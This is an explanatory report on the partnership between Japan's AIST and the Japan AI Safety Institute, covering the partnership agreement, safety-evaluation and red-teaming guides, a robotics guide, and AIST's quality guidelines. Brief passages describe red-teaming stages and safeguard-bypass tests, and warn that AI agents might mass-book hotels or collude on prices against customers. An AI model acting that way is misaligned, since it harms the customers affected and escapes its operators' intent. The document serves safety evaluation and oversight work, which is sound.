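# AIST and the Japan AI Safety Institute: partnership, contributions and division of labour

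## How AIST became a partner of J-AISI, 2018 to August 2024

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, or AISI in Japanese documents) is a small public body that studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems and publishes guidance for the people who build and supply them. The Japanese government launched it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that works on software security, data and digital skills. Five public organisations formally take part in J-AISI's work, including the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a research institute under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). By the launch, AIST had spent about six years on the related problem of how a company that builds software with machine learning can ensure its quality and prove it to a customer.

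### AIST and the quality of machine learning

In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, AIST described itself as one of Japan's largest public research organisations, tasked with "bridging" the gap between new technology and its commercial use. AIST (2024) describes its mission for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 as solving social problems and strengthening Japanese industry.

Yutaka Oiwa, who handles AIST's side of the partnership with J-AISI, traces the institute's interest in AI quality to about 2015. According to his *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (大岩, 2026), AIST set up a Committee for Machine Learning Quality Management in 2018 with AI developers and quality managers from more than ten Japanese companies, and discussions have continued almost weekly since. *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* (2022), by Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (小西, 大岩, 妹尾), three AIST researchers on the project, describes a committee that by then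 had members from twelve companies, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and Tokyo University of Science. IPA, METI and NEDO, the agency under METI that funds research and development projects, were observers. NEDO also funded the work, first as a year of preliminary research and then as a project from fiscal 2019 to 2023. AIST, NII, IPA and METI, all of which later took part in J-AISI, had therefore been discussing AI quality together well before J-AISI existed.

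Konishi and colleagues explain why ordinary quality control fails for machine learning. In conventional software, people write a detailed specification of what the program must do, then test each part against it. Developers use machine learning where nobody can write such a specification, and train the program on large amounts of data instead. Parts of the finished software then have no specification to test against. A company selling such software cannot reassure its customers, cannot show after an accident that it had taken reasonable care, and gets no commercial credit if its product is better than a rival's. The three researchers also acknowledge a national motive. They thought it would be hard for Japan to match the United States and China in developing AI, but saw an opportunity in quality management, a traditional Japanese strength.

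The committee's main product is the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. According to the guideline's web page, AIST published the first Japanese edition on 30 June 2020 and had published a fourth by December 2023, two months before J-AISI launched.

The guideline divides quality into three layers. "Quality in use" applies to the whole product; for example, a self-driving car should not hit things. "External quality" is what the product needs from its machine-learning component, such as recognising objects in all weathers and at all hours. "Internal quality" covers what developers can measure or manage directly, such as whether the training data include all those conditions. Developers work on the internal qualities to achieve the external ones. The second edition set three external goals (safety, performance and fairness), and by 2022 the committee had added privacy and security.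 The nine internal qualities range from analysing the problem to maintaining the system in service. For safety, the committee defined seven levels of strictness and matched four of them to existing industrial safety standards, because companies had asked for that.

One internal quality, "coverage of datasets", shows how this works in practice. It requires enough data, especially test data, for every situation the system has to handle, with none missing. The English text of the second edition, AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), illustrates it with a component that reads traffic lights from a car's camera. The developer begins by listing what can vary:

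- the light: green, yellow or red
- the time: day or night
- the weather: sunny, cloudy, light rain, heavy rain, snow or fog

A red light on a clear night is one combination, and these short lists, which AIST offers only as an illustration, give 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 of them. The developer next removes combinations that never occur (snowfall in summer) but keeps rare ones that do (snowfall in spring around Tokyo). A real system could have 10,000 combinations, too many to collect data for each one. The developer therefore merges situations into coarser groups that still capture the detailed cases where danger or a drop in performance is likely, then checks that each group has enough pictures. The lists leave out some variation, such as the height of the signals or their design in different prefectures, so the developer also has to make sure that the pictures do not all come from one city.

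Snow falls in Tokyo on perhaps one or two days a year, so a collection gathered evenly over the year would contain roughly three to five snow pictures in every thousand. That is very little data for training a car to read a signal through snow, or for testing whether it can. The guideline recommends raising the share of snow pictures above the natural rate, although this reduces another internal quality, "uniformity", which means that the data match the real frequency of events. It recommends the opposite for a program that forecasts a Tokyo shop's sales, because average profit matters most to the shop and heavy training on two snowy days could make the forecasts worse for the rest of the year.

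The guideline is voluntary, and its second edition applied only to supervised learning, in which developers train a system on examples labelled with the right answers. AIST also conceded that the guideline gave engineers an outline without the details they needed, so in 2022 it published the *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management*. The guide uses five invented systems as examples, including one that inspects metal castings and one that predicts house prices.

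The evidence that others used the guideline is specific, but it comes from AIST's own people. Konishi and colleagues report that METI, the health ministry and the fire agency used its framework in November 2020 for their own guideline on AI in industrial plant safety, and that IBM Japan built a diagnostic service on the guideline in 2021. AIST's work had thus already informed government guidance once, without the involvement of an AI safety institute.

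### The launch of J-AISI

J-AISI grew out of the diplomacy of 2023. In May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree international rules for generative AI, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct in October. The United Kingdom hosted its AI Safety Summit in November. In December, participants in the Hiroshima process agreed on a broader policy framework, and Kishida announced that Japan would set up an AI safety institute. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024) gives this chronology. In its English slides of July 2026, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), the institute no longer includes the British summit and traces its origin to the Hiroshima process alone.

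J-AISI launched on 14 February 2024 with Akiko Murakami, a former AI researcher at IBM Japan, as director. Murakami kept a full-time executive post at the insurer Sompo Japan and runs J-AISI alongside it. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), issued jointly with the Cabinet Office and IPA, listed three provisional tasks: research on criteria and standards for safety evaluation, work on evaluation methods, and cooperation with similar institutes abroad, such as the American and British ones.

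The same announcement contains the earliest official statement of AIST's role. METI promised to contribute to J-AISI by drawing on the knowledge and the domestic and international networks it had built up through IPA and AIST. IPA was providing the premises and the secretariat, but the ministry named no task, budget or staff for AIST. METI oversees both bodies (it shares oversight of IPA with the Digital Agency), so from the first day it could offer IPA as host and AIST as a source of expertise.

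J-AISI describes its own job as three roles:

- It supports the government by investigating AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards.
- It acts as Japan's hub for the subject, gathering news from industry and universities and bringing organisations together.
- It works with foreign institutes towards international agreement.

The list deliberately omits laboratory research. Japan AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), a slide deck from June of that year, states that "AISI is not an R&D organization". The institute also lacked the staff for such research. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) gives the size of the secretariat in January 2025 as about 30 people, including part-timers. The practical reason for including AIST in the structure is that an institute that has to create standards for a fast-moving technology without running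 a laboratory depends on the research of others.

### Ministries, institutes and AIST's two seats

By July 2026, J-AISI was a joint undertaking of twelve ministries and agencies and five organisations. The five organisations were AIST, IPA, NII, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and RIKEN, a large Japanese institute for basic science.

At the launch, METI named nine ministries and agencies and only four organisations, without RIKEN. Two weeks later, RIKEN's president was listed as a member of the new coordinating council. Japan AISI gives the founding number as ten ministries, apparently because it counts two units of the Cabinet Secretariat, one for national security and one for cybersecurity, separately. The ministries for health, agriculture and land, which bring METI's count of nine to the present twelve, appear in the minutes of a March 2025 meeting,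 Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2025).

AIST has a seat at two levels. The upper level is the council of ministries and institutes, which the Cabinet Office set up on 29 February 2024 to work out government policy on AI safety. Under its founding terms, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (Cabinet Office, 2024), the council's members include AIST's president, the heads of the other four organisations, J-AISI's director and senior officials from the ministries. The Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat runs the council.

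At the opening session, Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy, told the members that J-AISI could not produce good results without them, and asked them for staff as well as knowledge. AIST's president, Kazuhiko Ishimura, attended. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024), record only that ministries and institutes spoke about their cooperation and contributions, so it is unknown what Ishimura offered.

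J-AISI's Steering Committee sits one level down and discusses the institute's plans and other important business. J-AISI's director chairs the committee, and its members are the partner organisations and ministry officials of about section-chief rank. In mid-2024, J-AISI intended the committee to meet monthly. The council gives J-AISI the government's policy, and J-AISI reports its plans and results back. Ministries and institutes can also take part by lending people to J-AISI, through concurrent posts or secondment, according to Japan AISI's Japanese slides of July 2026, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

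In its status report, J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose many agencies work under different information rules and systems, and says its layers of governance make it hard to be flexible. These layers give AIST a say in both policy and planning, but as one member alongside a dozen ministries and four other organisations.

### What AIST signed up to

The partnership agreement covers how an institute like AIST works with J-AISI, which committee seats had left unsettled. It deals with who can use whose results, under whose name, and on what terms people can join or leave. J-AISI presented a draft to the council on 18 June 2024, with a director and an executive officer of AIST attending. The Cabinet Office did not publish the draft, and the minutes, Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第２回） 議事要旨* (2024), record only that members expressed their willingness to cooperate.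 The final text, Japan AISI's *日本ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュートパートナーシップ協定*, came into force on 6 August 2024.

IPA is the founder, and other organisations accept the rules by applying rather than by negotiating a contract. J-AISI has no legal personality of its own, so any private-law right or duty arising from the secretariat's work belongs to IPA (Article 4).

**Joint activities (Article 3).** The partnership covers joint research and surveys, advice from partners on J-AISI's activities, information from partners about their own safety work, publicity and liaison in Japan and abroad, and anything incidental to these. The activities are limited to what J-AISI and the partner have agreed.

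**Joining and leaving (Article 5).** An organisation other than the founder must already be doing work that contributes to these activities, accept the agreement, and have a recommendation from the responsible department of a ministry. METI was the obvious ministry to recommend AIST. J-AISI's secretariat checks the conditions and admits the applicant. There is no membership fee. A partner that stops meeting any condition loses its status. A partner can also leave, without consent or a notice period, by notifying the secretariat and giving a reason.

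Under Article 6, a partnership steering committee discusses the basic direction of the joint work. Its members are J-AISI, the partners and any others appointed under separate rules, and J-AISI reports to it on plans and results. J-AISI's organisation charts show only one steering committee, with the partners on it and the partnership's projects beneath it, so in practice this appears to be the same committee that oversees all of J-AISI's business.

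Article 7, the core of the arrangement, covers registered projects. Once J-AISI and a partner agree on which of the partner's work fits the partnership, and the steering committee has discussed it, the secretariat registers that work as a partnership project. J-AISI may then edit the information the partner supplies and use it in publications or reports to ministries, provided it makes clear whose work it is. The partner can attach special conditions when it hands the information over. Partners that present one another's projects must also name everyone responsible. AIST registered three projects in the month the agreement took effect. Japan AISI's *AISIの取り組み状況と今後の取り組み予定* (2024), a slide deck from that October, gives each project its own page and names AIST as the responsible body.

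Registration puts a shared label on work that a partner is already doing or has planned, and does not itself create new research. J-AISI can show this work to ministers and foreign counterparts without paying for it, while AIST gets a channel into government and the use of the partnership's name and logo (Article 10).

Under Article 9, J-AISI may appoint members of a partner's staff as survey members or research members of the partnership if the partner asks. Those appointed must cooperate with J-AISI's work as needed, which is about the closest the text comes to an obligation to do something for J-AISI. Because the request must come from the partner, J-AISI cannot appoint AIST's researchers on its own initiative.

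Under Article 11, each partner keeps the patents, copyright and other intellectual property from its own activities under the agreement, so an AIST guideline remains AIST's even after registration. The secretariat and all the partners share the copyright in works that the secretariat produces under the agreement. The secretariat manages that copyright, and any partner may copy and distribute the works if it credits the partnership.

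Partners must also keep secret any confidential matter they learn through the partnership, and separate contracts cover any further confidentiality a particular exchange requires (Article 12). The rule on amendments favours J-AISI, which can revise or abolish the agreement by notifying the partners after the steering committee has discussed the change. The text does not require each partner to consent (Article 13), but a partner that is unhappy can easily leave under Article 5.

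J-AISI cannot assign AIST a research topic, set it a deadline or demand a minimum amount of work, because every joint activity and every registration requires AIST's agreement. AIST still reports to METI.

The agreement provides no funding either. None of its articles provides for paying partners for research, advice or staff time, or commits to future funding. Public money for J-AISI's own work goes through other channels. For example, under METI's plan for one programme of surveys and analysis, *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025), the Cabinet Office transfers the funds to METI, which passes them to IPA as an operating grant. AIST has to finance its work for J-AISI under the agreement from its own budget or from a separate research commission.

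## What AIST gave to J-AISI's evaluation and red-teaming guidance

The partnership agreement allowed AIST to contribute to J-AISI's guidance but did not oblige it to. AIST's clearest documented contribution is to a July 2026 guide on robots, for which it led the working group. AIST's visible contribution to J-AISI's general guide to safety evaluation is the definition of one term.

### The evaluation guide

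J-AISI published its two main guides in September 2024, seven months after its launch. One sets out what to examine in a safety evaluation, and the other explains red teaming, in which testers approach a system as an attacker would to find its weaknesses. J-AISI revised both in March 2025 as version 1.10, and its web page for the evaluation guide lists a version 1.20 from July 2026.

J-AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is for companies that develop or supply AI systems. It is written mainly for the managers who run this work and the executives who are ultimately responsible for safety and have to find the staff and money for it. The guide focuses on systems built around large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. J-AISI derives ten evaluation perspectives from six elements of AI safety (human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy,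 security and transparency) and gives examples of risks and questions to check for each perspective.

A customer-service chatbot shows what this involves. Suppose that an internet provider's chatbot searches the company's manuals and the customer's records, and an LLM then writes an answer from what the search finds. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. J-AISI's ten perspectives would lead the provider to questions such as these:

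| Perspective | Example question for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | Does it refuse to help with a cyberattack? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Does its answer agree with the manual, and can the customer tell that a machine wrote it? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Do customers of different ages or nationalities get the same answer to the same question? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does it avoid harmful answers when a customer asks for medical advice? |
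| Privacy | Does it keep one customer's records from another? |
| Security | Are the access rights to the manuals and records correct? |
| Explainability | Can it show which page an answer came from? |
| Robustness | Does it answer consistently when the question contains typing errors? |
| Data quality | Are the manuals accurate? |
| Verifiability | Do the logs allow engineers to trace the cause of a wrong answer? |

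J-AISI suggests measurements, such as rating how toxic a chatbot's answers are on a numerical scale, but it sets no pass marks, so the provider has to decide what score is acceptable.

J-AISI expects companies to evaluate their own systems in most cases, with the people who build or supply the system in charge. It adds that experts from outside the project or the organisation can make the result more objective. The company evaluates the training data, then the model, then the complete system, and repeats the evaluation while the system is in use. Testing the complete system matters for a chatbot that searches manuals, because a sound model can still give a wrong answer if the search finds an outdated manual. J-AISI also recommends a management review of the company's safety policies, training and documents.

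Version 1.20 adds guidance on AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. If the internet provider lets its chatbot sign customers up for new contracts, a mistake could leave a customer with a contract they did not want. J-AISI lists service contracts among its examples of high-risk tasks. It recommends giving an agent access only to the tools it needs, recording what it does, and watching for actions that depart from what the user wanted. A person must also be able to intervene and stop the agent because, according to J-AISI, precautions at the design stage cannot catch everything it might do. The provider should therefore check the design documents and also run the chatbot in a realistic test environment, to see whether staff notice a problem and whether the stop function works.

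### Red teaming and the evaluation tool

The evaluation guide leaves deliberate attacks to the second guide, which is also for developers and suppliers. Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into three stages:

1. planning and preparation
2. planning and conducting attacks
3. reporting and developing improvement plans

The internet provider would therefore organise the exercise before anyone designed an attack, and would finish with a list of weaknesses and a plan for repairs. J-AISI wants the attacks to follow detailed scenarios and take place on the actual system.

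Version 1.10 of the red-teaming guide added a worked example. According to J-AISI's web page for the guide, the institute ran an exercise on a system with retrieval-augmented generation, the same design as the chatbot here. It then published a detailed account of the procedure and the documents the exercise produced, so that companies could see what a finished report looks like.

Even with a worked example, a company has to turn the guides' general questions into specific tests and data. J-AISI saw the need for expertise and some trial and error as an obstacle to wider use, so it released an evaluation tool with test data in September 2025, as its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), explains. The tool is a reference implementation of the two guides. It is free and open source, so companies can use it as it is or adapt the code and data to their own systems. J-AISI also expects it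 to help in talks with foreign institutes, because it can make Japan's approach more concrete than a guide alone.

About ten companies joined a J-AISI task force in October 2025 to compare the tool with their business needs and suggest improvements. About 100 people attended the task force's open meeting in February 2026, and the task force published its report in April. J-AISI acknowledges in the evaluation guide that software can hardly cover all ten perspectives, and recommends combining it with methods such as red teaming.

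### AIST's traces in the two guides

The documents establish only that J-AISI cited work AIST had published, not that AIST wrote text for these guides, advised J-AISI, or reviewed drafts as a committee member.

Version 1.10 of the evaluation guide has J-AISI's name on the cover and no named authors, committee list or acknowledgements. AIST appears in the reference list and in the glossary, which defines fifteen terms. Eleven of the definitions come from the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the Japanese government's general guidance for companies that develop, supply or use AI. One, for "large language model", comes from the fourth edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. Version 1.20 keeps that definition, although AIST had by then published a separate guideline on generative AI. Anyone can cite a public document, so the definition does not show that AIST took part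 in the work.

AIST may have had more influence indirectly. J-AISI based the evaluation guide on the *AI Guidelines for Business* and a survey of foreign documents and tools, according to its summary of version 1.20. Most of the concrete advice in those guidelines quotes AIST's quality guideline, according to slides that the Cabinet Office (2025) posted that November. Some of AIST's thinking could have reached J-AISI this way, but probably not much, because J-AISI drew mainly on the guidelines' common principles, such as fairness and transparency, and not on the concrete advice. It then compared those principles with American, British and Singaporean documents to arrive at its perspectives.

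AIST's advice and review are harder to trace. AIST could comment on plans and drafts through its seat on J-AISI's Steering Committee, but the seat alone does not show that it did. J-AISI interviewed experts for the new material on agents in version 1.20 but does not name them in its description of the interviews. They may have included AIST researchers. J-AISI's web page and annual report both present the worked red-teaming example as the institute's own, and neither mentions AIST in connection with it.

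### What other organisations did under J-AISI's name

J-AISI's name on a publication is weak evidence of who did the work. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan for strengthening the institute gives two examples. NII created a dataset for making the output of Japanese-language models safer and more appropriate, and J-AISI shared it with other countries under its own name. J-AISI also outsourced the development of a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information, then published it under its own name, although the electronics company NEC and others had built it. This appears to be the September 2025 evaluation tool, whose development J-AISI's annual report describes without mentioning NEC.

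The Cabinet Office cited these examples in criticising J-AISI for merely using the results of Japanese research institutes with expertise in AI safety instead of becoming their command centre. The office lists AIST among those institutes, but both examples concern other organisations.

In October 2025, J-AISI and NII began building a common set of safety tests for LLMs with other Japanese developers. Sekine (2025), presenting the project for NII's LLM research centre, explains that the government's guidelines need to be turned into concrete tests and scoring criteria. The draft plan covers eight areas, including general safety, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, agents and robotics. Each area has a group with one to three leaders. The partners intend to publish the training data but keep the evaluation data secret inside a testing platform, which would make it harder for developers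 to tune a model to the test.

According to Sekine, J-AISI handles the project's administration, and NII's centre pays for the first year from its own budget. J-AISI describes a larger role for itself, saying that it led the creation of the project. The two accounts are compatible, since J-AISI could have brought the participants together while NII supplied the money. The project also planned to ask J-AISI's partner organisations for help, which would include AIST. J-AISI's annual report does not give this kind of detail about AIST's share of the work on the two main guides.

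### The robotics guide

AIST's role is much clearer in J-AISI's robotics guide of 23 July 2026. The guide came from the robotics group of the Business Demonstration Working Group, where companies try out safety evaluation sector by sector. AIST leads the robotics group, according to its membership list. The thirteen other members include Hitachi, Fujitsu, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Panasonic Holdings, and Mitsubishi Research Institute provides the secretariat. The group worked with a similar one at the Robot Revolution & Industrial IoT Initiative, an industry council, under a memorandum of June 2025.

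The group based the guide on safety experiments with two uses of robots. In one, a robot takes spoken orders in a café and carries food to the tables. In the other, an operator remotely supervises several small delivery robots and steps in when necessary. The guide follows the format of the general evaluation guide, with its own set of nine perspectives. Some, such as privacy and explainability, also appear in the general guide, while others, such as physical safety and stable movement, are specific to machines that share a space with people.

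The café robot faces some of the same problems as the chatbot, but with physical consequences. If a customer says "take it over there", a robot that guesses the meaning may deliver the food to the wrong person or go into an area it should not enter. The group recommends that a robot ask again when an instruction is unclear, and hold back or call for human help when it is unsure of what it has recognised. Customers can also trust a robot too much. Someone who believes it will always steer around people may not step aside, and may be knocked over.

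The robotics guide also connects AIST with red teaming. The group recommends analysing the risks first, then testing in simulation, and only then using real machines with people present. It suggests adding red teaming where ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a problem, such as with malicious users or unexpected inputs.

AIST therefore led the preparation of one J-AISI guide. The membership list contains only organisations, so it does not show which passages AIST's researchers wrote or how much of the experimental work they did.

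### Staff links

The best-documented personal link between AIST and J-AISI is Yutaka Oiwa, deputy director of AIST's Intelligent Platforms Research Institute, who handles the partnership for AIST. That role does not in itself make him a J-AISI appointee.

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at J-AISI, including people who also held a post elsewhere. A note lists IPA and RIKEN as sources of these concurrent staff and does not mention AIST. This suggests that AIST was not a major source of them, but some AIST staff may still have worked at J-AISI. The note joins the two names with the Japanese particle *ya*, which usually introduces examples rather than a complete list, and it covers only concurrent posts, whereas an institute can also lend staff by full secondment.

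In standards work, the documented help goes from J-AISI to AIST. J-AISI reports that its standards staff continued to work on an AIST project about human-machine teaming (people and AI systems sharing a task) and AI management systems (the rules and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI). For the work on management systems, the staff consulted Canadian experts, including on a pilot assessment in the financial sector. J-AISI also used human-machine teaming as the test case in a related study of how independent bodies could certify AI systems.

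### AIST's own guidance for the same chatbot

AIST has also continued to publish guidance under its own name. The second edition of its machine-learning guideline covered only supervised learning, so it was a poor fit for a chatbot that composes free text. In 2025 AIST published the *Generative AI Quality Management Guideline*, and in March 2026 it added a guideline on multimodal AI, which handles images or sound as well as text.

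The three layers of quality in AIST's machine-learning guideline show how its approach differs from J-AISI's, though the 2025 guideline may arrange the work differently. For quality in use, a customer-service chatbot, for example, should solve customers' problems without causing them to pay for something they did not order. For external quality, its language model should answer questions about every tariff correctly. The internal qualities include the coverage of the data.

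Six products, five kinds of request and two styles of writing (clear or full of errors) would give the provider 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 combinations to cover. As with snow in the traffic-light example, some rare cases should make up a larger share of the tests than of real requests. For example, relatives rarely ask to close the account of a customer who has died, but a wrong answer could cause them real distress.

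Much of this overlaps with J-AISI's evaluation guide. Both institutes want accurate data, fair treatment, privacy and security, and expect a company to keep checking a system after release. J-AISI pays more attention to problems typical of generative AI. For example, it asks whether the chatbot manipulates customers and whether they realise a machine is answering. These questions do not clearly fit any of the external goals in AIST's machine-learning guideline.

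AIST's machine-learning guideline is more useful than J-AISI's general guide for deciding how much checking is enough. It has safety levels, which let a company demand more of a system that could injure someone than of one that could only annoy them. J-AISI's guide has no such scale. The internet provider could use J-AISI's questions to find risks it had overlooked, and AIST's method to decide which situations to test and how thoroughly.

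## AIST's safety research and what it must deliver to J-AISI, 2025 to 2027

The partnership agreement provides no research money, so other public programmes have paid for much of AIST's recent work on AI safety. NEDO commissioned a one-year project that ended in March 2026. By then, METI had drawn up a plan with targets for March 2027. The plan requires AIST to give J-AISI several reports by a fixed date.

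### The three registered projects

By September 2025, the partner organisations had listed twenty pieces of work under the partnership, including three from AIST. AISI Japan's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) dates AIST's entries to August 2024 and their latest update to 26 September 2025. They cover:

- **Standards and guidance.** AIST writes guidelines, aligns them with ISO standards and the risk framework of the US agency NIST, and helps Japanese companies apply them. It also translates international standards into Japanese ones.
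- **General evaluation and management technology.** AIST develops ways to check data, AI models and complete systems, builds prototype tools and carries out trial evaluations.
- **Evaluation methods for particular industries.** AIST prepares test scenarios, benchmark datasets and test environments for AI products and services.

AIST intends to use what it learns from the two technical projects to improve its guidelines and standards.

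The Japanese titles in AISI Japan's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025) match almost word for word the three research themes that METI set out in January 2025, so the partnership list and METI's funding plan describe largely the same programme. METI's plan came five months after the first registration but before the update, so the titles do not show whether METI funded work AIST had already planned or AIST reworded its entries to fit the funding.

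### The NEDO project

The Cabinet Office published METI's reason for the research in a plan. Researchers had studied many individual attacks on AI systems and defences against them, but METI believed they still lacked a systematic way to evaluate and manage safety. METI wanted such a method as a basis for safety standards, and was concerned that Japanese products would be at a disadvantage if other countries agreed the rules without Japan.

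NEDO selected AIST and two companies, Corpy and Citadel AI, through an open call. Citadel AI sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems. According to AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"*, Oiwa led the project from 23 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. The companies worked on guidelines and standards, while the University of Tokyo, Nagoya University, the University of the Ryukyus and Tokyo University of Science took on parts of the technical research. Neither AIST's project page nor METI's plan gives a budget.

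Part of the research covered AI models for science. In a tender for research support, AIST sought a contractor to collect and prepare examples of "harmful" scientific data. AIST wanted to reduce the risk that a model would generate something harmful or make predictions that contradict the laws of science. By May 2026, AIST had a database of harmful molecules and a prototype model for predicting whether an AI system's output would be harmful.

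Oiwa presented those two items in an overview of the results on 21 May 2026 at the launch event for JAI-Trust, a project to build safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Other results include a technique for making a model forget selected training data that leads to false information, and a set of background images that AI systems mistake for people. AIST also mapped the regulations and technical standards that companies face in Japan, the United States and Europe.

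METI had asked for trials on five AI products or services used in daily life, and for a test of the technology at one or more real sites. Oiwa's overview lists eight areas of application, from fairness in speech data to robots that touch the human body. It does not give the number of trials or their results, so it does not show whether the project met the two targets.

### Matching text and images

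The project's most detailed public product is AIST's multimodal guideline of 30 March 2026. It is mainly for systems that take in text and still images and answer in text. Developers of such systems often struggle to agree on what a correct answer is, because a picture contains much information and different users care about different parts of it.

AIST's solution begins by separating what text and images can both express from what only one of them can. Both can convey an object's colour and position, but a photograph cannot establish who made the object or what laws apply to it. AIST tests the match between text and image only for the shared information and recommends separate tests for the rest.

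For the shared information, AIST introduces a new measure called cross-modal reference ability, which is how well a system connects a thing in the picture with the same thing in the text. It has four levels. Suppose that the internet provider's chatbot lets customers send a photograph of their equipment:

| Level | What the system has to get right | AIST's example | The customer's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
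| 1 | Whether something is there, and what it is | There is a dog | There is a router |
| 2 | Which property belongs to which object | The car is red, not the house | The red light is on the router, not the telephone |
| 3 | How objects relate to each other | The book is in the box | The cable runs from the router to the wall socket |
| 4 | What the situation means | The crowd is at a festival, not a riot | The wiring looks dangerous |

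The customer's tariff is not visible in the photograph, so the provider would check statements about it against its own records.

AIST advises developers to choose the lowest levels that are enough for the job, and to use Level 4 only when they cannot avoid abstract judgement. For an online shop that drafts product descriptions from photographs, Levels 1 and 2 are mostly enough, and a person adds facts such as the material. A system that helps a new bridge inspector also needs mainly Levels 1 and 2. A system for a chief engineer, who has to weigh several signs of damage together, needs Levels 2 and 3 and sometimes an abstract judgement about which repair is most urgent.

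The tests should include near misses, such as two similar objects whose colours the system could easily swap. AIST also recommends marking whether the picture supports each sentence of an answer. The shop can then measure the proportion of supported sentences and how much time the drafts save its editors. The company sets its own numerical pass marks.

Most companies buy their models and cannot retrain them. AIST therefore judges the complete system, so that a company can make up for a model's weaknesses with output filters or by passing uncertain cases to a person. The first edition excludes agents that act repeatedly on their own, and AIST has left security for the next edition.

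### Help for companies and international standards

AIST also produced an evaluation protocol for generative AI and a guide to implementing it. Oiwa describes the protocol as a way of applying ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, to generative AI. For the internet provider, the standard covers questions such as who is responsible for the chatbot and when to evaluate it again. The protocol should therefore complement J-AISI's evaluation guide, which lists what to check in the system itself.

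AIST founded a consortium, the AI Quality Management Initiative, in December 2024 to bring such guidance into companies, and it began its activities in April 2025. The consortium says that Japan had no industry association for AI businesses, and that companies needed a place to cooperate on foreign regulation and form a common position on international standards. Its chair is Yoshiki Seo of AIST, who started the earlier NEDO project on machine-learning quality. In slides posted by the Cabinet Office, Seo argues that companies have to take risks to use AI in business, and that they need a standard for judging when they have done enough.

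In March 2026, one of the consortium's working groups published a framework for agreeing on AI quality, which includes a requirements sheet. It addresses the problem that buyers and suppliers of AI components may have different ideas of good quality. The consortium advertises close links with J-AISI as a benefit of membership, but in September 2025 cooperation with J-AISI's Business Demonstration Working Group was still under discussion.

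According to the consortium, AIST has led the coordination of Japan's contribution to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, since the committee was created in 2017. This is AIST's own account, in a text meant to attract members, but it lists specific work, including contributions to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety.

Functional safety means engineering systems so that faults do not injure people. In a February 2026 talk, Oiwa said engineers traditionally list every risk, build a countermeasure for each one and check that it works. With machine learning, they cannot reliably build in a particular countermeasure, so they have to match the training data to the risks and test the finished model more thoroughly. Generative AI adds another problem because a company usually gets its model from a developer who did not build it for that company's purpose. Oiwa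 proposes putting safeguards around the model, which in a sense returns to the methods of conventional software.

A follow-up document, ISO/IEC 22440, was still a draft in February 2026. According to Oiwa, it is in effect a supplement to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety.

### Risks five to ten years ahead

Oiwa bases his case for looking further ahead on how quickly methods for safety and quality mature. He estimates that they took about 60 years for conventional software and about 12 for machine learning, and he suggests, with a question mark, that they might take three for large language models. In July 2025, Oiwa and his colleague Koichi Konishi argued that society would be too late if it waited for harm to appear before developing technical measures and rules.

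AI agents illustrate the problem. Many hotels offer free cancellation, which works because a person books only a few rooms, but an agent could book an enormous number. The hotel's system would be working as intended, even though its designers had assumed a human customer without writing that down. Oiwa also warns that agents setting prices could drive each other's prices up and down without limit, or collude against some customers.

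The project's medium-term outlook on AI risks, presented in May 2026, tries to anticipate such problems five to ten years ahead. It sets out 15 research items, which fall roughly into these groups:

- making hidden assumptions explicit, turning rules into a form that machines can read, and studying how AI understands safety and ethics (items 1 to 3)
- improving AI's grasp of the physical world and its ability to apply lessons from known cases to new ones (items 4 to 6)
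- going beyond safety measures for a single field, detecting behaviour outside a system's intended scope, and getting a system to hold back when it should not decide (items 7 to 9)
- adapting to different regions, cultures and contexts (items 10 to 12)
- combining technical, organisational and social measures (item 13)
- preparing for new kinds of AI and sudden changes in technology (items 14 and 15)

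The hotel problem belongs mainly to the first group. The list is a research agenda, and AIST plans to revise it after discussions in Japan and with risk researchers in Cambridge, Edinburgh and the United States.

For now, Oiwa proposes two safer kinds of agent. One works in a single field, where developers can assess the risks in advance. The other acts like a secretary, preparing things for a person, asking for confirmation and doing nothing irreversible. A general agent that does whatever a task requires would need an analysis of risks across all of society, which Oiwa considers very difficult.

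### METI's plan for 2026

Under METI's January 2026 plan, published by the Cabinet Office, J-AISI runs trials with companies and writes safety documents for particular industries, while AIST does the research and passes its results to the trials. METI describes the two parts as a single effort in which information should flow both ways.

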